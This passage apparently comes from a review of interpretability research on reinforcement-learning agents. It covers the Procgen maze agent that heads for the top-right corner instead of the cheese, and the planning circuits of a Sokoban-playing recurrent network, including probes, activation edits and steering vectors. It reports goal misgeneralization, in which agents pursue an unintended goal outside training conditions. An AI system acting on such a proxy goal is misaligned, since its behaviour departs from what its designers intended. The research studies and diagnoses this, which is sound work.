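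Some designers now build a map into the agent. The legged robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) explores mazes with a memory laid out like the space around it. During training, an extra part of the network learns to reconstruct the maze from that memory, so it is no surprise that the maze can be decoded. But the memory's layout would make it easier to test whether the robot uses the map. A researcher could erase the part for a corridor the robot has already explored, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the robot explores that corridor again.

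## A maze-solving network that heads for the cheese or for the corner

Agents that navigate houses receive their goal as an input, so researchers at least know what they asked the agent to reach. An agent without this input has to learn a goal from its rewards. One such agent is a mouse in a maze game from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which can be anywhere in the maze in the original game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right part of the maze, then tested it with the cheese anywhere.

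Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) trained 15 networks, varying the region where the cheese could appear during training from one square to 15 × 15 squares. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, focuses on the one trained with a 5 × 5 region. This network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it sees the whole maze at every step. When the cheese is outside the region, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top-right corner in others, and occasionally to neither.

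### Two goals that training never separated

In a training maze, the cheese is always close to the corner, so the routes to them are nearly the same. At most points along the way, a snapshot shows the same action whether the agent is heading for the cheese or for the corner, as in the corridor with the fixed target.

In training, the cheese can be on any free square of the 5 × 5 top-right region, so an agent that always walked to the exact corner would often miss it. Detecting cheese was therefore useful for the last few squares, but only inside that region. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right region, then to the cheese if it is there" fit the training mazes about equally well, and they lead to different behavior only when the cheese is outside the region.

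Even if we save the network's activations as well, we still can't tell whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner, because in the training mazes an activation that is high whenever the cheese is further up is also high whenever the corner is further up.

Value estimates can even suggest the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates alone would suggest that the agent wanted to reach the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the estimate was highest just before the wall.

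### Predicting the choice from the layout

Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour by running it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one direct path to each place and at most one decision square. They also removed mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239 runs.

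The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time in mazes held back from the fitting. It used three distances:

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
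| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so greater distances make the agent less likely to reach the cheese. The coefficients only make sense if the distances are measured in standard deviations from the average. With an intercept of 1.355, the agent then has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.355), or about 79%, of reaching the cheese in a maze where all three distances are average. If the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and the other distances stay the same, the probability drops to about 49%. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the exact sizes of the coefficients, but the distance from the corner is also the most important of the three according to the accuracy figures.

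Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier and longer post about the project. The mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour in another maze where the cheese is further from the corner.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese attracted more attention. This distance ignores walls, so it should not affect an agent whose goal is to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible. Mini and colleagues concluded that visually close cheese "activates" the agent's pursuit of it, even after allowing for the number of steps.

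The evidence for this is thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues report that the coefficient for this distance never changed sign in their checks, but in their tables it is 0.523 in a regression on six distances and −0.516 in the regression on three. They also repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese in regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, and the coefficient was zero in three networks and positive in one. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13. Even the agent trained with the 15 × 15 region, which covers more than a third of the 25 × 25 grid, was therefore more likely to head for the cheese when it was near the corner.

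Mini and colleagues take the predictability as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. It does show that the choice isn't random, but a network with a single goal could be just as predictable if it failed to detect cheese far from the corner, where cheese never appeared during training. The regression also predicts only whether the agent reached the cheese, so it treats runs that ended at neither place the same as runs to the corner. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed those runs as exceptions, and later wrote that the agent's goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top-right".

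### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues recorded activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the activations are positive at the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They checked all the channels and found 11 that follow the cheese this way.

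To test whether these channels affect where the agent goes, the researchers used resampling, which replaces some of the activations from one maze with those from another. Suppose maze A has its cheese at the bottom right and maze B has its cheese near the top. The researchers run the network on maze B and save the activations of the 11 channels. They then run it on maze A, swap in the saved activations halfway through the calculation, and let the network finish. The other 117 channels still contain what the network computed from maze A.

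If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their values with values from another maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved when it is not. Across 200 mazes, this resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

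Even if the idea is right, we shouldn't expect a figure close to 100%, because the new location may be down the same passage as the old one, or the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway. The 40% also includes every change of action, not just turns towards the new location. In the published examples, the agent often went to the new location if it was near the top right. When the saved values came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

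The 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the location of the cheese. A second test makes this clearer. The researchers resampled each channel in 30 mazes and measured the average change in the action probabilities over every free square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

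These averages are small partly because most squares of a maze are in passages where the right move doesn't depend on the cheese. The comparison with random channels supports the researchers' hypothesis, since only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was in a different place. But about 70% of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained when the cheese was in the same place, and under the hypothesis almost none should have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result was weaker than they had expected, and suspect that they had picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general.

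### Steering the agent with one number

The researchers next tried to steer the agent to a chosen location by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the cheese.

To measure how well this works, they chose a target square, made the edit there, and looked at the probability of each correct move on the direct path from the start. They summarised a path of *n* moves by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

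normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a path has three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance of walking the path without a wrong move. The path's score is the cube root of that product, 0.6. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable.

With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, the average move probability over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55. It was 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk a ten-step path directly only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, that would rise to 2.6%. In either case, the agent could still arrive after some wandering.

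The edits made the agent more likely to reach target squares at every distance from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but squares far from that route were harder to steer it to. The edits didn't fully control where the agent went, and much of its attraction to the top right remained.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, as Hilton and colleagues had the same experience with buzzsaws in CoinRun. Another possible explanation is that placing one large number in an otherwise unchanged grid only crudely copies the pattern that real cheese produces. Researchers could separate the two explanations by copying the complete pattern of the 11 channels from a version of the same maze with cheese on the target square. If real cheese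 still worked better, the difference would have to come from the other channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team had found channel 55 with the help of a simpler edit, the cheese vector. To make one, they ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step the mouse took.

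Turner and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that has only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

At the start, subtracting the vector gives (0, 2), exactly what the network would compute without cheese. Elsewhere in the maze, the match isn't guaranteed. Suppose the mouse has moved and the activations are now (4, 5) with the cheese in view. Subtracting the vector gives (3, 4). This removes all of the cheese's effect if the network would compute (3, 4) on this square without cheese, but only part of it if the network would compute (2, 4).

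Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network alone. In many mazes the edited agent behaved just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the picture, but in a few it behaved differently.

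A vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This is because a convolutional layer processes each part of the picture locally, so the cheese changes activations mainly around its own position. Subtracting the vector removes the pattern at that position. If the cheese in the second maze is elsewhere, the subtraction alters a spot with no cheese and leaves the pattern at the real cheese unchanged. A small mismatch matters little because the 16 × 16 grid is coarser than the 25 × 25 maze, so two squares in the maze span only about 1.3 cells in a channel.

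This explanation also accounts for why adding the vector has almost no effect. The network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal in the same place adds no information.

To compute the top-right vector, researchers alter a maze so that a path reaches the extreme top-right square, then subtract the network's activations in the original maze from its activations in the altered one. Adding this vector makes the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it doesn't make the agent less likely to. When researchers add it and subtract the cheese vector at the same time, the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the top right.

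Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for reaching the corner, which the top-right vector increases. Subtracting the vector should then lower that priority. Both vectors come from changing something visible in the maze, so the top-right vector may instead make the network respond as if there were an open path to the extreme corner. The researchers could have tested this by adding the vector in mazes that already have such a path. It should still have an effect there if it raises a priority, but little if it only signals an open path.

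### What the channels added to the statistics

The regression left open whether the agent overlooks cheese that is far from the corner. The channels make the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. In the published examples, channel 55 marks the cheese in various parts of the maze, so the network has detected it by halfway through its layers. The edits show that the agent's movements depend on this information. No amount of data on where the agent went could have shown either of these things or revealed which number to change.

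But you can't tell from a snapshot of channel 55 whether the agent will go to the cheese. The three distances are more useful for predicting this. They show that the agent gives much more weight to cheese near the corner, a rule that nobody had found any sign of when looking at the 11 channels.

Turner and colleagues' post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", and a reader asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the agent to a place that moves with the cheese. The choice of word matters little for the edits, since changing either the agent's goal or its belief would redirect it. It does matter for predicting how the agent will choose between the cheese and the corner, because an agent can know where the cheese is and still ignore it.

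A researcher could combine the two kinds of evidence by adding the strength of channel 55 at the cheese to the regression and checking whether the accuracy rises above 82.4%. If it does, the snapshot contains information about the choice that the layout doesn't. If not, the network must weigh the cheese against the corner in other channels or later layers.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looked at a later layer of the same network, its last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, which makes the way to the cheese up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them. In mazes like those in training, when this channel's total activation was high, the cheese was almost always up, and the agent went up.

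When the cheese was outside the 5 × 5 region, the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes where channel 121 was high, but it usually didn't find the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for moving right. When the cheese was outside the region and channel 73 had a high total at the decision square, the agent went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% of cases. In the other cases, the path on the right led to the corner.

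"Go up" is a better name for channel 121 than "the cheese is up", but the difference showed only in mazes where the cheese was not in its usual training position. In the training mazes, a probe for the direction of the cheese would have scored almost perfectly on this channel, so someone who had studied only those mazes would have had good reason to choose the second name.

The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up seldom helps. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. It newly succeeded in 157 mazes and newly failed in 35. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent upwards, and that in these mazes the push often leads it away from the cheese. It doesn't explain why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner, which the author leaves as the next question.

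*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a Sokoban-playing agent, lists the work of Mini and colleagues among studies that find what a network represents but don't analyse the algorithm it has learned. This is a little harsh, since Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's route by editing those representations. But Turner and colleagues had conceded the main point, writing that they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels.

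### Later work on mazes and cheese

Some later studies use the corner maze to test ways of training agents. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) adds a reward model trained on a language model's preferences. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the game with a simpler maze generator and moves the favoured corner to the top left. These studies try to fix the agent's behaviour, so they are less useful for learning what a snapshot can explain.

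Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, tried to make the network itself easier to analyse. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each filter's output passes through a function that sets negative values to zero, which makes it hard to trace an activation back to the weights. Oozeer and colleagues instead multiplied the outputs of two filters. For any direction in the layer's output, the weights then give an exact sum of simple terms:

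output = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

Here *x* is a small patch of the layer's input, each *f* is a pattern that the layer compares with the patch, and each λ is the weight of that pattern. Agents with these layers learned four Procgen games, including the maze, about as well as agents with ordinary layers.

Oozeer and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. At most layers the probes scored between 99% and 100% on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed cheese and false alarms. The first layer already scored 99.88%, which is expected because the cheese is visible in the image.

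Breaking down the probe was more informative. The most important combination of channels accounted for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 combinations to reach 90%. This fits Mini and colleagues' finding, in a different network, that information about the cheese is spread over many channels. Oozeer and colleagues traced the top combination back through the previous layer and found two patterns that together act as a cheese detector. One responds most strongly at the cheese, and the other suppresses responses to other things.

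With only the two most important patterns kept in each channel, the agent still solved 20 test mazes as well as before, which shows that a few patterns are enough for solving mazes. The paper describes its results as showing that the probes are causally relevant, but showing that the detector guides the agent would require removing or moving the detector's response and checking whether the agent misses the cheese.

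By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied only behaviour, without looking inside their agents. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

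They then tested whether an agent's choices fit a single score for each object. Under this model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores 1 point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time, a prediction that doesn't require testing A against C. For 108 agents, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

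Training didn't require the agents to be this consistent, since they had only ever had one object to pursue at a time. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second one. If both goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, but the reverse was true of an earlier agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The particular colours and shapes may explain the difference, since Brown and Young found that crosses were especially influential and black had hardly any influence.

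Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model represents the agent by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them to increase reward. They report that the model predicts well, even for types of training history not used to fit it.

Such a model would need an extra term to handle the cheese and the corner, because it assigns scores to objects and the corner is a location. Mini and colleagues' regression suggests that this term might lower the value of the cheese as its distance from the corner grows. Fitting the model to the 15 original networks would show whether the size of the training region is enough to predict how each network chooses, without first examining its internal channels.

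## Plans read from the memory of a Sokoban agent

In the maze-solving network, some channels mark where the cheese is, and editing them can send the mouse to a different place, but nobody found a record of the route the mouse was about to take. The memory of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban contains such a record. Researchers have decoded it, changed it, and traced much of the computation that produces it.

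### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Choosing whichever move looks best at the moment often fails, so researchers use the game to study planning.

The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory consists of grids with one cell for each square of the board. Most of this research uses a version with three recurrent layers of 32 channels each. The layers run in order, and the network runs through them three times before each move. Each pass through all three layers is called a "tick".

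The designers gave the DRC no simulator for trying out moves, but according to Bush and colleagues, it plays Sokoban better than MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game. It also solves more levels with extra time before its first move. Guez and colleagues took such results as signs of planning. A large set of rules of thumb might also produce them, so two teams looked inside trained agents.

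Bush and colleagues gave their agent an 8 × 8 board with a symbolic code for the contents of each square. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used colour images of 10 × 10 pixels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024, revised 2025). Each pixel is one square, and the outer ring is always wall. Neither agent has to recognise objects in a realistic picture. Both see the whole board at every step, so unlike a first-person agent, they don't have to remember places out of view and can use their memory for intermediate results. This makes plans easier to look for, but the findings may not apply to an agent that navigates with a camera.

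### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares right and then one square down. The correct answers to the second question are "right" for the box's square and the next one, "down" for the square where the box turns, and "never" for squares where no box will pass. Drawn as arrows, the answers trace the box's route.

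The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each episode ended. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels to train the probes and on 1,000 others to test them. The smallest probes took as input the 32 activations at one square in one layer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board.

The correct answer about boxes is "never" for about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always gave this answer would be about 90% accurate. The table therefore gives the average F1 for the four directions, for probes that read the second layer's memory.

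| What the probe reads | Agent's next step | Next box push |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memory at one square | 82% | 92% |
| Board at one square | 6% | 8% |
| Memory in a 3 × 3 patch | 86% | 93% |
| Board in a 3 × 3 patch | 35% | 41% |

The memory at one square is almost as informative as the memory in the surrounding patch, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan at the matching position. The raw board is a weak baseline at this scale, since one square of it doesn't show where the nearest target is. The comparison rules out explanations based on simple local rules, such as "a box next to a target will move onto it". It doesn't show how well a probe would do on an untrained network's memory, a control that Dwivedi and colleagues used with their navigation agents. However, Bush and colleagues probed earlier versions of their agent, and the scores rose over the first 50 million steps of training.

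The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, and in some cases they show a complete solution early in the level. They also contain mistakes, even in published examples that the researchers selected because at least one layer held a complete plan. The box routes have far fewer mistakes than the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent first works out where the boxes should go and then adds the walking in between.

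### Steering the agent onto the longer route

A decoded plan could be a forecast that the agent doesn't use to choose moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels that can be solved by either a short route or a long one. In one set of levels, the agent has to walk to the area with the boxes, and in the other it has to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

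The researchers steered the agent by adding the probes' weights to its memory. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had moved past that point. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

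| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did surprisingly well in several cases, though their results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The box edits in the third layer are the most convincing, because random weights hardly ever worked there.

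Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, and the agent did this in all 200 levels unless it had extra time before moving. When Bush and colleagues added the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearer box out of the way, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Damage to a network seldom improves its play, so this is good evidence that the added weights had the intended meaning.

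Success again depended on the layer. In the second layer, adding the agent's step into the corridor was highly successful, but adding the push was no better than adding random weights.

### How often the agent uses what a probe can read

Handmade levels with two workable routes are favourable conditions for steering. Taufeeque and colleagues tried edits on difficult levels from a standard collection, at moments spread through the agent's normal play. Their edit also adjusts its own strength:

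h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here *h* is the list of activations at a square, *p* is the list of probe weights for the direction the researchers want, and α is the score they want that direction to reach. The direction's current score is *h · p*, and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose there are only two activations, with *h* = (1, 0) and *p* = (2, 1). The score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. If the target score α is 12, the score is 10 too low. The squared weights in *p* add up to 5, so the edit adds 10/5 = 2 copies of *p*. This gives activations of (5, 2) and a score of 5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12, and it is the smallest change that reaches the target. If the score had already been 12 or more, the edit would have changed nothing. The simpler method that Bush and colleagues used always adds one copy of *p*, which gives (3, 1) and a score of 7.

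Raising one direction's score can also raise another's, so Taufeeque and colleagues set the scores of the other answers to 0. They then checked whether the agent's action changed as intended. Besides directions, they probed for the next box the agent would push and the next target it would fill.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Intended change, average | Intended change, best of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
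| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the box's direction and the agent's direction differ by only 14 points in F1, but edits to the box's direction work about seven times as often. A researcher with only the F1 scores would have no reason to expect such a difference. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but edits based on it work less often than edits to the agent's direction.

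Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the "best of three" measure because the box edits seemed to fail when they would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. The measure counts a success at each moment if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such a dead end. But three attempts have a better chance of success than one, whatever the reason for the failures. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.493)³, or 87%, of cases. The same calculation for the other three probes gives 20%, 16% and 13%, almost exactly the reported figures. The rise to 82.5% is therefore not evidence that dead ends caused the failures, although they may have caused some.

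### Why an edit can fail when the agent uses the information

The 7.1% for the agent's direction is far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved in their third layer, but the two experiments made different edits. Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short route as "never" and left the agent a good alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent stood, and the alternative was often a bad move. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and edited only the long route, their success rate also dropped, more for the agent's path than for the box's.

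Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that editing a single square leaves the memory with contradictory information. The edited square might encode "left" while its neighbours still encode a route to the right. Since the network recalculates its plan several times per move and still receives the board as input, it can undo the edit. In one nearly empty level, the agent followed an edited box route for as long as the researchers kept editing, then calculated a shorter route and switched to it when they stopped.

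An edit can also target information that matters only some of the time. While the agent is pushing a box, the box's route determines where the agent has to walk, so the agent's own direction adds little. But in a level with two equally good paths, editing the agent's direction on the first step was enough to commit it to either one. Averaging over all moments hides this difference, so a fairer test of the agent-direction probe would use only moments when the agent is walking freely and has at least two reasonable paths.

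The strength of the edit, α, also matters. If α is too low, the plan doesn't change, and if it is too high, the agent starts to move at random. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the best α for each probe, but even that value is a compromise across thousands of different positions.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the information.

### What a series of snapshots adds

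A snapshot of the memory shows the plan at one stage of calculation. To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. This gave it 15 extra ticks, and they decoded the plan at each one. The later plans predicted the agent's moves better. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their agent, whose plans also got longer. Once the plan had formed, their probe could predict about 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

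F1 measures whether the agent sticks to a plan, even a bad one, but the extra time also improved the agent's play. In Taufeeque and colleagues' study, waiting six steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. In levels the agent could solve only after waiting, without the wait it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked another box.

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Someone watching only the frames and actions could reasonably conclude that it was lost. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops and think that most of them give the agent time to finish its plan.

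At the start of a loop, the decoded plan had an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other levels. This fits the paper's explanation, but poor plans have more room to improve, so one would expect some of the faster improvement anyway.

The interventions are more persuasive. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. After replacing a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. New agents trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving stood still more often, while the total number of steps they spent looping or waiting stayed about the same.

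A probe trained to detect from the memory whether the agent was in a loop reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. The agent may have no internal representation of waiting, so a researcher would be unlikely to discover this habit from one snapshot, even though it is part of how the agent solves levels.

For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory on the same game. A probe decoded its box routes with an F1 of 84.5%, so the network must work out most of a plan from a single image. But because it starts again with each new image, its plans didn't improve over successive steps.

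### Whether the agent searches

Both teams agree that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues think it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several routes in parallel. Their evidence comes mainly from drawings of decoded plans in handmade levels. In one example, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced the first one. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating its first plan and rejecting it.

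In levels changed in ways the agent had not met in training, the decoded routes adapted when walls appeared or disappeared partway through, and the agent formed plans for extra boxes and targets. Memorised solutions would be unlikely to do this. However, one route may replace another in the drawings for many reasons, and the drawings don't show whether the network predicted the blocked corridor.

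Taufeeque and colleagues use a stricter definition of search, which requires a process to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the one with the highest value. They saw their agent replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several at once and compared them. They concluded, with "low confidence", that it doesn't search in this sense.

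Part of their evidence comes from a probe for the agent's estimate of future reward. When applied to the whole memory, the probe accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. Every step lowers the reward by a fixed amount, so the probe can get most of the estimate by counting the squares on the planned path, without the network having to compare plans. When the researchers applied the probe to one square at a time, they looked for the values of different routes and found none.

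The researchers also compared the agent with A*, a standard search program that keeps track of the most promising options. The agent did not need correspondingly more waiting time on levels where A* examined more positions. This suggests that the agent doesn't work like A* with the distance estimate they chose, though they acknowledge that it might search with a different one.

### Reading the plan from single channels

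*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* continued the dispute by studying the network's weights. It is much more detailed than Taufeeque and colleagues' study, but it is not an independent check, because four of that study's seven researchers carried it out on the same trained agent. They inspected all 96 channels of the memory and found 59 that hold parts of the plan, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the agent can store two different pushes for the same square.

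To check these labels, the researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Disabling all the path channels in this way reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Disabling 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while disabling the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the last two groups are the same size, the difference between them can't be due to the number of channels disabled.

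Editing the channels directly worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, by a measure like "best of three". The paper compares this with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes and concludes that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal. That conclusion is too strong. The improvement is large for the agent's direction, but the margins of error overlap for boxes, and the earlier tests used hard levels while this study mostly used medium ones. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely vary along with the plan, and an edit based on those weights changes all of them.

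The weights between the path channels show how a plan grows. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. One set of filters detects the box and the target and activates the "right" channel on squares 1 and 6. Another set copies activation to neighbouring squares in both directions along the route. In a simplified version where activation spreads one square at a time, it reaches squares 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, and the two parts meet. The filters that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

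Walls produce negative activations. The same filters spread these activations back along the route, which weakens that route and lets an alternative grow. The researchers tested this on 512 levels. They found moments when part of a plan faded next to a square with a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels.

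When two routes require different pushes from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. The researchers demonstrated this in a level with two equally good routes. Activity for one route normally faded within a couple of steps, but both routes stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between the two channels.

This settles much of the disagreement in favour of Bush and colleagues. The agent builds routes from both ends, can hold competing routes at once, and has a mechanism for choosing between them. It is less clear whether this choice counts as evaluating outcomes. *Path Channels* compares the activations to a value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the reward favours shorter solutions, and the activations don't measure length.

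In one experiment, the researchers started the agent with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. This is closer to choosing whichever route is completed first than to comparing lengths. In normal play, the agent behaves as if it compared lengths because short routes tend to take fewer ticks to complete. The experiment used a single handmade level and an artificial starting memory, but the result is hard to reconcile with a network that adds up the length of each plan.

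The account also led to a correct prediction about a level unlike those in training. Few explanations of an agent's strategy have passed a test so far from the original recordings. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. If the copying filters extend a plan, strengthening them should help. The researchers increased the weights that update the memory by 20%, and the agent then solved the level. To run the network on boards of this size, they had to replace its final layers with a simple probe for the next action.

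The researchers found similar channels and filters in four other agents with the same design, but a different kind of network might solve Sokoban in another way. Their explanation doesn't cover how the agent decides when to leave one box and start on another. They also couldn't identify why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan.

### Where a subgoal is readable and where it can be changed

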